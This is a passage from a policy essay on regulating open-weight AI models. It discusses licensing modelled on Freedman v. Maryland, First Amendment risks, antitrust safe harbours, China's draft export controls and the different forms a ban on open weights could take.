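The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The Court required the censor to decide quickly and, if it wanted to stop a film, to go to court and prove its case. A licensing law for weights could follow that model, with published safety standards and a short deadline. ARI's proposed emergency orders are similar because they would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

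The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic had none of these features. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a licensing system might be necessary but criticises the government for acting without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds.

Strong speech protections also reduce safety. If the government misses its deadline and the developer may then publish, nobody can undo the release. A longer deadline gives testers more time but looks more like censorship. Early notice of training would ease this conflict by letting the government prepare its tests before the developer applied for a licence.

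Duties that do not restrict publication, such as giving notice of training or protecting weights from theft, carry less constitutional risk. Public reporting requirements still carry some risk, because laws that force AI companies to disclose information may also violate the First Amendment, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. They describe California as an early test.

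### Safe harbours and bans

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes using a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability, to encourage open releases. Leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. To get it, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. Developers could then plan around American models instead of depending on Chinese ones.

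This scheme applies only when a company chooses to claim the antitrust protection. It would reach none of the three test cases unless the developer joined, and a small institute has little need for that protection. The scheme does put evaluation before publication, but the schedule could create pressure to pass a model, because a failure would leave the company behind on its commitment and the public without the promised release.

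CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* connects open release with AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without depending on foreign suppliers. China's draft export controls make this a practical concern. The Wire China reports that the options the commerce ministry discussed with Chinese companies went as far as barring public release. If that happened, countries that have built services on Chinese weights could keep the versions they already have but might not receive better ones.

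Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* adds that activists need open models to resist authoritarian governments. A government can order a hosted service to block a dissident or hand over records, but it has much less control over a model that runs offline. This is a strong argument against banning open weights in general, but it does not show that activists need the few models that could help someone start a pandemic.

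In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. The answers depend on what the ban forbids. A government could forbid its companies to use foreign open models, repositories to host them, or developers to publish them at all.

A ban on business use would do the least for safety. Amodei opposes it because people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that banning Chinese models would also invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. A hosting ban would leave existing copies in circulation.

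Only a ban on publication takes effect before copies of the weights spread, but a general ban would also stop the many releases that add little risk. Supporters of open weights claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, which Amodei disputes. He argues that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to develop. The balance may be different for software, where a defender can use the same model to find and repair a flaw. A ban limited to models that fail a test for a specific danger could allow for that difference, but testers would need access to the weights before publication and the authority to make the developer wait.
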